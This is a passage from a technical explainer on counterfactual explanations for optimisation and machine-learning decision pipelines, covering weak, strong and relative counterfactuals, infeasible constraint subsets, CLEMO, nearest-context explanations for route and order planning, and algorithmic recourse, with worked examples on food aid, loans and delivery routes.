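The relative answer, with α = 1, is to cut the price of her wheat from 500 to 29.1. At that price, a basket with her beans, rice and wheat would cost no more than the original one, but the program would buy 1,750 grams of her wheat and still none of her beans or rice. The weak answer is to cut the price of her beans from 1,434 to 150 and of her rice from 1,336 to 75. These prices create a tie, which the solver broke in the test in favour of the first supplier's wheat. She would have cut her prices by about 90% or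 more and sold nothing. The researchers found no strong answer within two hours.

They did find one when they also let the nutrients change. It includes cutting both the price and the energy content of the beans to zero. The calculation is limited only by the ranges the user sets, so the result can be a food that nobody could produce.

Weak and strong counterfactuals are hard to compute because the changed prices and the resulting purchases are both unknown, and the conditions for optimality multiply unknowns. The acceptable changes can also form separate regions, so a search that improves its answer in small steps may stay in a region that doesn't contain the best answer. For the full food-aid problem, weak counterfactuals took up to a minute when only prices could change, but every calculation reached the one-hour limit when nutrients could change as well.

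Relative counterfactuals avoid most of this because they don't require the wanted solution to be optimal. Prices still multiply quantities, but Kurtz and colleagues replace each price-times-quantity term with a single unknown, the amount spent. If the allowed changes for each product form a bounded, convex range that doesn't depend on changes to other products, the set of possible answers becomes convex. With suitable measures of distance, finding a counterfactual is then about as hard as solving the original program. On the largest problems in NETLIB, a standard collection of linear programs, this version took about 5 seconds on average. The direct version took between 95 and 203 seconds and sometimes reached its 30-minute limit. The comparison is not exact because the two versions measured distance differently.

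Relative counterfactuals are the easiest kind to compute, but they support the weakest causal claim because they describe an option that somebody would still have to impose. A strong counterfactual predicts what the software would return.

### Decisions in whole numbers

Many decisions, such as whether to open a depot, can't be fractional. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) extends weak and strong counterfactuals to optimisation problems with whole-number decisions.

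One of their small examples has three items that cost 1, 2 and 2 and contribute 1, 3 and 2 towards a requirement of 3. The cheapest way to meet the requirement is to choose item 2 alone. Suppose someone wants item 3 included, but only the contributions of items 2 and 3 can change, and only by whole numbers.

| Change | Optimal choices | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Item 3 contributes 3 instead of 2 | Item 2, or item 3 | Weak |
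| Item 2 contributes 2 instead of 3 | Items 1 and 2, or items 1 and 3 | Weak |
| Item 2 contributes 1 instead of 3 | Items 1 and 3 | Strong |
| Items 2 and 3 contribute 2 and 3 | Item 3 | Strong |

Both weak changes have size 1 and both strong changes have size 2, so neither question has a single smallest answer. "Item 3 contributed too little" and "item 2 contributed too much" are equally good explanations. Software that returns only one hides a choice that may matter to the people responsible for each item.

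Engelhardt and colleagues proved that deciding whether any weak or strong counterfactual exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems by difficulty. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any on its level. The first level includes the problems in the class NP, for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. Even checking a proposed counterfactual is hard, because it involves solving the changed program to see which decision is optimal. Explaining a decision can therefore be harder than making it. The result holds even if every decision is yes or no and only one constraint can change.

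Their exact method for changes to a constraint tries each possible value of the optimal cost in turn. For each value, it looks for the smallest change that rules out every lower-cost solution while allowing a wanted solution at that cost. Listing every lower-cost solution in advance would take too long, so the method adds one only when it finds that the current change doesn't rule it out.

The tests covered 960 problems with 10 to 40 items and allowed each weight to change by up to 5%. The method found a smallest counterfactual for 668 problems and established that 250 had none. The other 42 reached the 10-hour limit. One of the solved problems again had several equally small counterfactuals. The chosen items exceeded the requirement by 43 units, so removing 44 units made the choice fail. Taking 42 units from one item and 2 from another led to the same new choice as taking 41 and 3.

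Larger problems can be manageable if only a small part of the problem can change. The method found counterfactuals for 22 of 44 route-planning problems, in 15 seconds on average. These problems had 45 to 262 locations, and only one resource constraint could change in each.

In *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026) later developed a faster approximate method that also allows several constraints to change. It draws random changes to the parameters and solves each changed program twice, once requiring a wanted solution and once without that requirement. If the optimal costs match, the change is a weak counterfactual. A decision tree then learns to separate changes that work from changes that don't. Each split tests whether a particular solution would still be feasible. The method finds the nearest point in each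 promising branch and tries to move it closer to the original parameters.

On 125 problems that both methods solved, the median size of the change was 37 for the new method and 36 for the exact one. The new method took a median of 21 seconds, compared with 989 for the exact method. The comparison slightly favours the new method because it could use fractional changes, while the exact method had to use whole numbers. The new method also missed 13 counterfactuals that the exact method found, and found two that the exact method missed. A failed search therefore does not prove that no change would have worked, and a person who receives an approximate answer may be told to make a larger change than they need.

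### Why an option is impossible

Sometimes the constraints rule out the wanted decision. A minimal infeasible subset is a set of constraints that can't all hold together, but can if any one of them is dropped. The deletion algorithm finds such a set by removing constraints one at a time, putting a constraint back only if removing it makes the conflict disappear.

The shop's owner might ask why the order doesn't cover the forecast of 104 units. Suppose the lorry holds two pallets and the storeroom holds four.

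| Requirement removed | Can the others hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the forecast | Yes, with two pallets | Put back |
| Lorry holds two | Yes, with three pallets | Put back |
| Storeroom holds four | No | Leave out |

The explanation is that two pallets on the lorry can't cover the forecast, and the storeroom is irrelevant.

If the storeroom also held only two pallets, the problem would have two minimal infeasible subsets, one with the lorry and one with the storeroom. The algorithm returns only one of them, depending on which constraint it tests first. If it first removes the lorry constraint, the storeroom still causes a conflict, so the lorry stays out and the explanation includes only the storeroom. If the owner then built a bigger storeroom, the order would not change, because the lorry also limits it. A remedy has to break every minimal infeasible subset, so knowing one subset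 may not be enough to find a remedy.

### A satellite schedule

*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) uses the deletion algorithm to explain schedules for satellites that photograph the Earth. A satellite can accept a customer's order only if it can take the picture, store it and later send it to a ground station. When an operator asks why an order is missing, the software forces it into the schedule and solves again. If no schedule can include the order, the software gives a minimal infeasible subset as the explanation. Otherwise, it reports which other orders would drop out and how much value would be lost. In the tea and coffee problem, a similar answer would be that ordering 50 boxes of coffee means giving up ten boxes of tea and $10 of profit.

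Khan constructed one test case with three satellites, ten orders and a single ground station on Svalbard, in the Arctic. Two of the satellites never come within range of the station. The third does, but it has only 1.6 GB of free storage and each order needs 1.8 GB. The optimiser scheduled one order and rejected two in favour of more valuable ones. The other seven were impossible.

The explanations for those seven cited 15 constraints, and all 15 passed Khan's checks that each was part of a real conflict and necessary for it. The algorithm guarantees this result if the code is correct, so a second test was more informative. The kinds of constraint cited in each explanation were changed, for example by adding storage, and the problem was solved again. All seven orders then became possible.

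Khan compared these explanations with those from a simpler tool that examines the finished schedule without access to the solver's constraints. For two of the seven orders, the tool listed the lack of a ground-station contact as a cause, as well as a lack of storage. Extra storage alone was enough to make both orders possible, so an operator who also paid for ground-station time would have wasted that money.

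Three other orders could have gone to either type of satellite, but one type lacked a contact and the other lacked storage. The simpler tool reported only the missing contact. Khan considers this omission the more consequential error, but also says that removing either obstacle would have made the orders possible. An operator who acted on the incomplete explanation would therefore still have succeeded, and would only have missed an alternative that might have been cheaper.

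These percentages come from seven orders in one artificial case. Khan, who works for the company Serana AI, built both the test case and the simpler tool, and counted the tool's answers as errors when they differed from the new method's. The new method gave the same explanations with eight different random seeds for the solver, but Khan did not vary the order in which the deletion algorithm tests constraints, and that order changes the answer in the storeroom example. Speed is a smaller concern, though explanations took 14 minutes in total for a batch of 200 orders, compared with under 15 seconds for batches of 25 to 50.

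### CLEMO

A manager may want to know how the parameters affect a decision in general, rather than the answer to one question. One approach is to apply LIME to the solver, treating the parameters as features and fitting a separate simple model to each output. Because these models predict the cost and each part of the decision separately, their predictions may be inconsistent with one another.

Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025), in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, give a two-variable example:

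maximise x₁ + x₂
subject to 4x₁ + a·x₂ ≤ 10, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0

The parameter a is 4.1. Separate linear models fitted to a small sample of nearby values predict that x₁ is about 0.11a and x₂ is about 0.59a. The predicted decision would use about 11.7 units of a resource, but only 10 are available.

Their method, CLEMO (Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization), fits all the models together and penalises such contradictions. It minimises

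Σᵢ wᵢ [ ‖g(θᵢ) − h(θᵢ)‖² + R(g(θᵢ)) ]

Here θᵢ is one altered set of parameters, h(θᵢ) is the solver's objective value and decision, and g(θᵢ) is the simple models' prediction of both. The weight wᵢ is larger for parameters closer to the original. The penalty R grows when the predicted objective value differs from the predicted decision's actual objective value, and when the predicted decision breaks a constraint. For yes-or-no decisions, a logistic model with a matching error measure replaces the linear one.

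The researchers compared CLEMO with separate LIME-type models on three problems. The scores below measure incoherence, so lower is better, and they are comparable only within a row. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Its row covers one of the four instance types they tested.

| Problem | Value mismatch, separate | Value mismatch, CLEMO | Broken constraints, separate | Broken constraints, CLEMO |
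|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 112.52 | 6.91 | 54.55 | 21.08 |
| Knapsack | 0.24 | 0.08 | 5.49 | 0.01 |
| Vehicle routing | 12.35 | 11.77 | 802.55 | 780.26 |

CLEMO greatly reduced the contradictions in the first two problems, with little or no loss of accuracy. On the knapsack problems, its prediction error was 10% to 12% higher. For vehicle routing, the improvement was only 3% to 5%, although Otto and colleagues call it significant. Vehicle routing was also the most realistic of the three problems, with 16 customers, four vehicles and a solver that doesn't guarantee the best routes.

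Because the samples come from changing parameters and running the solver, CLEMO's coefficients describe how the parameters affect the solver's output, at least on average near the original case. But coherent predictions can still be wrong. In the two-variable example, the true solution at a = 4.1 is 2.5 units of x₁ and none of x₂, and it switches entirely to x₂ once a falls below 4. A linear model can't reproduce this jump, even with a penalty for broken constraints. A counterfactual is better suited to finding where the decision switches.

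### Ties and the solver's path

When several solutions are equally good, the costs and constraints don't fully determine the decision. The food supplier who made the weak price cuts might sell a lot or nothing, depending on which of the tied baskets the solver returned. The rest of the explanation lies in the software, perhaps in its version or its random seed, and the equation for the decision needs another input:

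s = f(c, A, b, solver settings)

Kurtz and colleagues advise that if the desired solution is already tied for best, the explanation should cite a secondary reason from outside the program. They also suggest computing counterfactuals for a particular algorithm. This would be less demanding than computing a strong counterfactual, which must work whichever solution the solver returns.

Settings matter even more when a solver stops before it has proved that its answer is the best. Otto and colleagues gave the vehicle-routing software five seconds to search. With more time it might have found different routes for the same customers and costs, so the time limit is a possible cause of the routes it returned. A tester can check this by rerunning the original problem with a longer limit and several seeds.

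Counterfactuals can also depend on the software that computes them. Kurtz and colleagues found that changing the solver's accuracy settings, or turning off its initial simplification step, could produce a very different weak or strong counterfactual. Sometimes they could not confirm that the result was a counterfactual.

For integer programs with integer costs, Engelhardt and colleagues give a test that doesn't depend on how the proposed change was found. The tester applies the change, then calculates the lowest cost overall, among desired solutions, and among undesired solutions. The change is a weak counterfactual if the lowest cost among desired solutions equals the lowest overall, and a strong one if the lowest cost among undesired solutions is also higher.

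## Finding the nearest situation in which another decision would win

When a company's new route-planning pipeline disagrees with its older way of choosing routes, the company may want to know when the old route would have been the better choice. A counterfactual on the solver's parameters would identify a different cost or limit under which the old route wins. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2023) instead presents a method that takes an alternative decision, such as the old route, and finds the context closest to the present one in which that decision would be better.

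### Decisions from weighted past cases

The pipelines they explain do not rely on a single forecast. Given a new context x, the predictor assigns each past case i a weight wᵢ(x), which is larger when that case's context resembles the new one. The weights add up to 1. The optimiser then picks the allowed decision z with the lowest weighted average cost:

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · c(z, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is what happened in case i, such as the demand or the travel times, and c(z, yᵢ) is what decision z would have cost in that case. Bertsimas and Kallus introduced this approach, weighted sample-average approximation, in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (2014).

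Forel and colleagues consider two kinds of predictor. A nearest-neighbour predictor gives a weight of 1/k to each of the k past cases whose contexts are most similar to the new one. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases into groups, called leaves, through a series of tests on their features. Each tree divides its weight equally among the past cases in the same leaf as the new context, and the forest averages these weights over all its trees.

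*Prescribe-then-Select* (2025) points out that the neighbours here approximate the whole distribution of outcomes, not just its average. Suppose the shop's predictor gives a weight of ½ each to a week with a demand of 40 units and a week with a demand of 60. The average is 50, which one pallet would cover. But at the earlier costs of $20 for each missing unit and $1 for each unsold one, ordering one pallet costs $105 on average and ordering two costs $50, so the optimiser orders two.

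With both kinds of predictor, the weights change in jumps. A small change in the context usually leaves the same past cases in use, so the decision stays the same.

### Three routes and four past trips

An invented delivery driver can take a north, south or middle route. The records contain four past trips, with the travel time in minutes on each route:

| Departure | North | South | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
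| 7:00 | 40 | 20 | 38 |
| 9:00 | 40 | 28 | 22 |
| 11:00 | 24 | 30 | 26 |
| 13:00 | 20 | 34 | 30 |

The only feature is the departure time, and the predictor uses the two nearest trips. For a noon departure, those are the trips at 11:00 and 13:00, and the north route has the lowest average. The driver usually takes the south route and asks when that route would be better.

| New departure | Trips used | North | South | Middle |
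|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 11:00, 13:00 | 22 | 32 | 28 |
| Just before 11:00 | 9:00, 11:00 | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| Just before 9:00 | 7:00, 9:00 | 40 | 24 | 30 |

Forel and colleagues define a relative explanation as a context in which the alternative is at least as good as the decision the pipeline originally chose. An absolute explanation is a context in which the alternative is at least as good as every allowed decision, which makes it optimal. A time just before 11:00 is only a relative explanation, because the south route is then better than the north route but worse than the middle one. A time just before 9:00 is an absolute explanation, because the south route is then better than both.

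Every absolute explanation is also a relative one, because a decision that is at least as good as all the others is at least as good as the original choice. The nearest absolute explanation therefore can't be closer than the nearest relative one. In the example, the driver would have to leave just over three hours earlier for the nearest absolute explanation and just over one hour earlier for the nearest relative one.

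These explanations compare both decisions in the new context, whereas the relative counterfactuals of Kurtz and colleagues compare the alternative with the original decision's cost in the old context.

Neither kind of explanation is guaranteed to exist. If a fourth route had taken longer than the north route on all four trips, it would lose to the north route under any weights, because its weighted average would also be longer. A route that always took one minute longer than the south route would have a relative explanation but no absolute one, because it would beat the north route before 9:00 but would never beat the south route.

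The shop would face the same limit if it weighted past weeks instead of using its forecasting formula. Demand in its records is always 60 or 100 units, and in both cases three pallets would have cost $50 more than two, so no number of website visits could make three pallets the better order.

### The search for the nearest context

The method first calculates how much more the alternative would have cost than the original decision in each past case:

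δᵢ = c(z_alt, yᵢ) − c(z*, yᵢ)

Here z_alt is the alternative and z* is the original decision. For the driver, the four differences are −20, −12, +6 and +14 minutes. The search for a relative explanation is then:

minimise the distance from x to the present context
subject to Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · δᵢ ≤ 0

At noon the weighted sum is +10. Just before 11:00 it is −3, so the condition holds.

With one feature and four trips, anyone can check every possibility by hand. With many features and a hundred trees, there are far too many combinations, so Forel and colleagues use an integer program. For a random forest, the program has a yes-or-no variable for each leaf of each tree, recording whether the new context falls into that leaf. Constraints ensure that a single context could reach all the chosen leaves. The weights are sums of these variables.

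This program extends the one in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021), which was for models that sort cases into classes. The extension adds only continuous variables, so the search is about as hard as it was for classes. For a nearest-neighbour predictor, each past case has a variable that equals 1 if the case is chosen and 0 if not. Exactly k cases must be chosen, and they must be closer to the new context than the rest.

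Absolute explanations are harder because the alternative has to match every allowed decision, and there may be too many to list. Linear problems have a shortcut called duality. Let C be the list of weighted average costs per unit of each decision variable, and suppose the constraints are Az = b and z ≥ 0. The alternative is optimal if some list of numbers μ satisfies:

Aᵀμ ≤ C
Cᵀz_alt ≤ bᵀμ

The first line guarantees that no allowed decision costs less than bᵀμ. The second requires the alternative to cost no more than that, so nothing can be cheaper. (Forel and colleagues write the constraints as Az ≤ b, but the condition they give is the one for Az = b with z ≥ 0.)

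In the two-road problem, μ is a single number. The first line requires μ to be at most 1, the cost of the fixed-cost road, and at most ĉ, the forecast cost of the other. If the alternative is to send all traffic down the fixed-cost road, the second line requires μ to be at least 1. Both lines can hold only if ĉ is at least 1, which is exactly when the fixed-cost road is optimal. The search looks for μ and the new context together.

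For other problems, the method solves the easier relative problem repeatedly. It finds the nearest relative explanation and runs the optimiser there. If the alternative is optimal, the search ends. Otherwise, the method excludes that region, requires the alternative to beat the newly found decision as well, and searches again. For the driver, the first search stops just before 11:00, where the optimiser returns the middle route. In the second, the alternative must beat both the north and middle routes, and the search stops just before 9:00. Because each round finds the closest remaining candidate, the first candidate for which the alternative is optimal is the nearest absolute explanation.

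Forel and colleagues compared the two approaches on a route-planning problem. Repeated solving was faster for random forests with many past cases. The duality condition was faster on average for nearest-neighbour predictors, although the times varied widely.

### Tests on orders, shipments and routes

They ran simulations of several planning problems, with 100 trials in each setting:

- ordering 20 products with a limit on the total order, using two features;
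- planning production and shipping from four warehouses to 12 locations, using three features;
- finding a route through a grid with 112 road links, using four features;
- finding a risk-averse route through a smaller grid with 24 links, where the optimiser minimises the average of the worst 20% of travel times.

The table gives averages for a random forest with 100 trees and 200 past cases. Distance is the sum of the changes to all features, so distances can be compared only within a row.

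| Problem | Relative, seconds | Absolute, seconds | Relative, distance | Absolute, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.48 | 4.41 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Shipments | 0.47 | 14.35 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Routes | 1.41 | 5.50 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Risk-averse routes | 45.20 | 48.63 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

For orders and shipments, the change needed to make the alternative optimal was about three times as large as the change needed to make it better than the original decision. For routes, the two changes were almost the same size.

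Nearest-neighbour predictors with k = 10 were slower in most settings, and their absolute explanations took 24 to 204 seconds. Relative explanations for random forests took only a few seconds, even with hundreds of features and thousands of past cases. With 500 features, the explanations changed fewer than four on average, partly because the distance measure favours changing few features.

The tests were easier than real use in one respect, because every alternative decision was certain to have an absolute explanation. The researchers drew a second context at random and used the pipeline's choice for it as the alternative, so that second context was itself an absolute explanation. In real use, the alternative may be a route that a dispatcher has chosen out of habit, which may not be optimal in any context.

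In a further test that matters more for a causal reading, Forel and colleagues added two features unrelated to demand to the ordering problem. Relative explanations mostly changed the two features that did affect demand, while absolute explanations changed all four about equally, probably because the trees had picked up chance patterns in the irrelevant features. To make one exact combination of 20 order quantities optimal, an absolute explanation has to reproduce nearly the same weights on past cases, including the part that depends on those chance patterns. A manager who read an absolute explanation as a list of what drives demand would therefore be wrong about half of the features listed.

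### From midday to morning in Los Angeles

Forel and colleagues also applied the method to Uber's records of travel times in downtown Los Angeles. The road network had 45 junctions and 93 links. They trained the forest on 1,000 past observations, using the period of the day, temperature, wind speed, rain, visibility, day and month as features. The optimiser searched for a route from east to west that minimised the average of the worst 30% of travel times.

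In one midday context, the pipeline chose a northern route. The researchers asked when a southern route would be better. Finding the nearest relative explanation took 43 seconds and finding the nearest absolute one took 63 seconds. Both searches found the same explanation, that changing the period from "Midday" to "AM" and leaving the other six features unchanged made the southern route optimal.

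They suggest this means traffic on the southern route is heavier around midday than in the early morning. That may be true, but the explanation only compares the routes with each other, so it doesn't show this. The southern route could also win in the morning because the northern one is slower then. In the driver's example, moving the departure from noon to just before 11:00 shortens the southern route by only 3 minutes but lengthens the northern one by 10. The pipeline already has the weighted travel times for both routes, so an explanation could easily include them.

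### What a nearest context establishes

An absolute explanation makes a causal claim about the software that is easy to check. Anyone can enter "AM" instead of "Midday", rerun the pipeline and see whether it returns the southern route, or one that ties with it. A relative explanation supports a weaker claim. If the driver enters a time just before 11:00, the pipeline returns the middle route, which was not part of the question.

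A nearest context can be right about how the pipeline behaves but wrong about the world. In the shop's original pipeline, a promotion week with 200 visits leads to an order of two pallets, and the nearest context that raises the order to three has 201 visits. But demand is 100 units either way, so the third pallet would go unsold.

The search also lets features change independently. The Los Angeles explanation moves the trip to the morning but keeps the midday temperature, wind and visibility. For a shop week with no promotion and 100 visits, the nearest context that leads to three pallets has 201 visits and still no promotion, a combination that never occurs in the shop's ordinary records.

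### Plausibility constraints

Restricting the search to realistic contexts is a partial remedy. Parmentier and Vidal distinguish two kinds of restriction. Plausibility constraints require the new context to resemble the data, while actionability constraints limit how the present context can change. For example, a feature that can't change must keep its value, and one that can only increase must not fall.

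Parmentier and Vidal measure plausibility with an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random. Unusual records tend to end up alone after a few splits, so a short average path through the trees marks an outlier. The integer program can follow these paths as it does those of the predictor's trees, and can reject any context whose average path is too short. Forel and colleagues build on the same program, so their search can include this constraint too.

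*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) used an exact method to find nearest counterfactuals for classifiers on ten datasets, with and without the plausibility constraint. The constraint raised the share of plausible results from between 18% and 96%, depending on the dataset, to 100% in all ten, but the median search took about 2 to 11 times as long. The 100% was guaranteed, since the same isolation forest both imposed the constraint and judged the results. The low shares without the constraint are more informative, because they show how often the nearest counterfactual is an unusual case.

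In the shop, a plausibility constraint has mixed effects. It doesn't rule out the promotion week with 201 visits, because that is an ordinary week. The error there comes from treating visits as a cause of demand, which can't be detected by checking how common a context is.

For the week without a promotion, the constrained search would reject 201 visits alone and return 201 visits together with a promotion. Such a week could happen, and actual demand would be higher. But the predictor ignores the promotion field, so the explanation would include a change that doesn't affect the software's decision. The constraint would also hide the weakness that led to an unneeded third pallet when the owner bought clicks, so an auditor looking for such failures would do better to search without it.

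Even if a context is common, the owner may not be able to bring it about. Whether the owner can depends on how the features affect one another, so *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) recommends causal models for making counterfactual explanations actionable.

### Neural networks and maps

The integer programs of Forel and colleagues work for random forests and nearest neighbours. *CF-OPT* (Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to pipelines with neural networks. In its main example, a network looks at a map from the video game Warcraft and estimates how hard each area is to cross. An optimiser then finds the easiest path from the top left corner to the bottom right. An explanation is a similar map on which a different path would be easiest.

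A direct search for the nearest map produced changes so slight that the researchers had to magnify them tenfold to make them visible. The terrain looked the same, but the network's cost estimates changed enough to redirect the path. Such inputs, known as adversarial examples, are correct system-level explanations. They would interest someone testing how fragile the pipeline is, but a planner cannot learn from them which terrain favours which path.

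Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues get visible changes by training a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each map into 64 numbers and rebuild it. The search then changes those numbers instead of individual pixels, with a penalty for combinations that would be unusual among real maps. In tests on 40 explanation tasks, the penalty made the results more plausible, as measured by how well an autoencoder could compress and rebuild them. This measure is close to what the method is designed to achieve, so it is weaker evidence than a test with people would be.

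The method improves its answer in small steps, so, unlike the integer programs, it can't guarantee that the result is the nearest one. It also requires continuous features, which rules out a change from "Midday" to "AM".

They also introduce ε-explanations, for people who have no alternative in mind. An ε-explanation is a nearby context in which the current decision would be worse than the best one by at least a chosen percentage. If the driver chose 30%, the ε-explanation would be just before 11:00, when the north route takes 32 minutes and the best route takes 24.

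### A set of acceptable decisions

Ramírez-Ayerbe and Frejinger (2025), in *Relative Explanations for Contextual Problems with Endogenous Uncertainty*, let the user describe a set of acceptable decisions, such as any plan that includes a particular site. They apply this to a company choosing where to open facilities, when that decision affects where customers go. They assume the company already knows how customers choose.

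Their small example has four customers, three possible sites and two competing facilities. The company can open two sites, and the best choice is sites 1 and 2, which capture a demand of 1.88. The researchers then ask how attractive the sites would have to be for a plan that includes site 3 to capture the same amount. The smallest change raises the attractiveness of site 1 by 0.35 and opens sites 1 and 3. When they add a penalty for changing customers' choices too much, the nearest change instead raises the attractiveness of site 2 by 0.479 and opens sites 2 and 3. Which site's attractiveness has to change therefore depends on how "nearest" is defined.

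The penalty also made many of the larger problems faster to solve. With 100 customers and 20 possible sites, of which the company could open four, the average time fell from 2,585 to 425 seconds.

Ramírez-Ayerbe and Frejinger write that the first change makes it optimal to open site 3 instead of site 2. This does not follow from the definition they use, by Kurtz and colleagues, which compares the new plan with the old plan's original result. A more attractive site 1 would also help the old plan, which opens sites 1 and 2. That plan would then capture more than 1.88, and sites 1 and 3 only 1.88, so the optimiser would still choose the old plan. Rerunning the optimiser with the new attractiveness scores would reveal the mistake.

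## Explanations that tell someone what to do

Someone who wants to bring about a nearest context has to act in the world, where changing one feature often changes others. The actions a person can take to obtain a different decision are known as algorithmic recourse. (In stochastic programming, "recourse decisions" are something else: they correct a plan once an uncertain quantity becomes known.)

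Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, warn against treating a nearest counterfactual as a list of things to do. In one of their examples, a team is choosing where to plant rice for a better harvest. Based on a counterfactual, the team might choose higher ground. But if the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the predicted harvest there may be no better.

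### The cheapest way to get a loan

Another of their examples is an earlier version of Beckers's bank, which adds an applicant's salary to five times their savings and compares the total with 225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores 200,000, which is 25,000 too low. If each feature could change separately, the applicant would need either $5,000 more in savings or $25,000 more in salary. But people in this example save 30% of their salary:

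savings = 0.3 × salary + U

U stands for everything else that affects savings. To find out what a $10,000 pay rise would do, Karimi and colleagues use the same three steps as in the drug example:

1. Abduction infers this applicant's U, which is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Action sets the salary to 85,000 and leaves the equation for savings in place.
3. Prediction recalculates savings as 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the score as 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

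| Change | Salary | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 more in savings | $75,000 | $30,000 | 225,000 |
| $25,000 more in salary, savings held fixed | $100,000 | $25,000 | 225,000 |
| $10,000 more in salary, savings respond | $85,000 | $28,000 | 225,000 |

The smaller pay rise is enough because each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the score directly and 1.5 through savings. (If the score has to exceed 225,000, as in Beckers's version, the applicant needs slightly more in each case.)

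Which change takes the least effort depends on how one measures effort. Measured in dollars, it is the extra $5,000 in savings. Karimi and colleagues instead divide each change by the range of that feature in the data. Salaries have a much wider range than savings, so by this measure the $10,000 pay rise takes about half as much effort as the extra savings. But an applicant with a generous relative and no prospect of promotion would find it easier to increase their savings.

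Their method searches for the least demanding action whose consequences, worked out in these three steps, change the decision. They tried it on German credit records. A predictor had classified a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. Under the nearest counterfactual, he would have had to wait six years. The least demanding intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42% less effort than the counterfactual.

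For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than the easiest intervention when the predictor was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The new method, which looks for the easiest intervention, could not have done worse, because it can choose any action the older method can. The percentages therefore measure only how much effort it saved, and they assume that the linear equations the researchers fitted to the records were the true causal model.

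### Features that change without being set

A causal model also distinguishes features that a person can set directly from those that change only as a result of other changes. Nobody can directly set their credit score, but it may rise when their salary or savings do. A search for recourse should therefore let the credit score change without recommending "raise your credit score".

The intervention do(savings = 27,500) cuts savings off from salary, as if the applicant had stopped saving out of their pay, but a gift from a relative adds to savings while the applicant keeps saving. Suppose the applicant receives a $5,000 pay rise and a $2,500 gift. If the model treats the gift as an addition, savings reach 25,000 + 1,500 + 2,500 = 29,000, and the score is 225,000. If the model fixes savings at 27,500, the score is 217,500, and the same plan appears to fail. Karimi and colleagues allow both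 kinds of intervention, so someone who knows what the variables mean has to choose between them.

### Starting a promotion in an ordinary week

In an ordinary week, the shop's website gets 100 visits and the shop orders two pallets. The nearest context in which it orders three has 201 visits. The owner can't decide how many people visit the website, but can start a promotion.

Abduction gives U = 100 − 100 = 0. Setting P to 1 raises visits to 200 and the forecast to 100 units, so the order stays at two pallets rather than rising to three. The promotion still raises demand from 60 to 100 units, so customers buy the 40 units that would otherwise have stayed on the shelf.

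The first step matters because the answer can differ from week to week. In a week with 101 visits and no promotion, U is 1. A promotion then brings 201 visits, the forecast is 100.4, and the optimiser orders a third pallet that isn't needed.

### What is enough to guarantee a decision

Someone who already has a favourable decision may want to know what guarantees it. Beckers defines three kinds of guarantee, which differ in what may happen to the other variables:

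| Kind of sufficiency | The chosen values guarantee the decision |
|---|---|
| Weak | if nobody intervenes on any other variable |
| Direct | whatever values the other variables take |
| Strong | if nobody intervenes on a named set of variables that carry the effect, whatever values the rest take |

For strong sufficiency, the chosen values must also determine the value of every variable in the named set.

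In his version of the bank, savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An income of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 produce savings of $40,000 and a score of 250,000, so the applicant gets the loan. These values are weakly sufficient. But an applicant who hears that their income and deposit are enough might spend $20,000 of the savings. The score would then fall to 150,000 and the bank would refuse the loan, so the values are not directly sufficient. They are strongly sufficient if the explanation adds that nobody may interfere with the savings.

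Savings of $45,001 are directly sufficient, since they are enough at any income. Renting a safety deposit box isn't sufficient in any of the three senses, because it doesn't affect the bank's decision.

Beckers argues that an explanation should list the variables to leave alone, so that people know what could invalidate it. This is more practical than requiring direct sufficiency, which would rule out many useful explanations.

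### What would have changed the decision

Under his definition, a counterfactual explanation gives two values of an input. The first, together with some other inputs at their actual values, must guarantee the decision that was made. The second, together with the same other inputs, must guarantee a different decision. Both guarantees depend on nobody intervening on a certain set of variables, which is the same for both.

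The applicant was refused because their salary was $75,000 rather than just over $85,000. This explanation assumes that the initial deposit is $2,500 and that salary and deposit still determine savings in the same way. If the explanation left out the second condition, the applicant might take a better-paid job, spend the extra $3,000 instead of saving it, and be refused again.

Explainable AI methods usually hold every other feature fixed, which gives the higher figure of just over $100,000. That is the right answer for someone testing the software, or for an applicant who intends to save none of the pay rise.

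### Two inputs that are each enough

Counterfactual explanations run into difficulty when each of several factors is enough to guarantee a decision, which philosophers call overdetermination. Beckers imagines a loan applicant with an income of $250,000 and an initial deposit of $50,000, and therefore savings of $125,000. Either the income or the savings is enough to guarantee the loan, whatever the other amount is.

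Neither input passes the usual test for a cause, which asks whether the decision would have been different without it. With no income, the applicant would still be approved, because savings of $50,000 give a score of 250,000, and the income alone would also be enough. Both inputs have to change to reverse the decision, so the only irreducible set contains both. Yet it would be odd to say that neither of them caused the approval.

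Beckers's definition of an actual cause compares an input's value with a specific alternative. The value must belong to a sufficient explanation with no redundant parts, and the alternative must not be able to replace it. An alternative can replace the value if it would guarantee the same decision without requiring additional inputs or requiring that additional variables be left alone.

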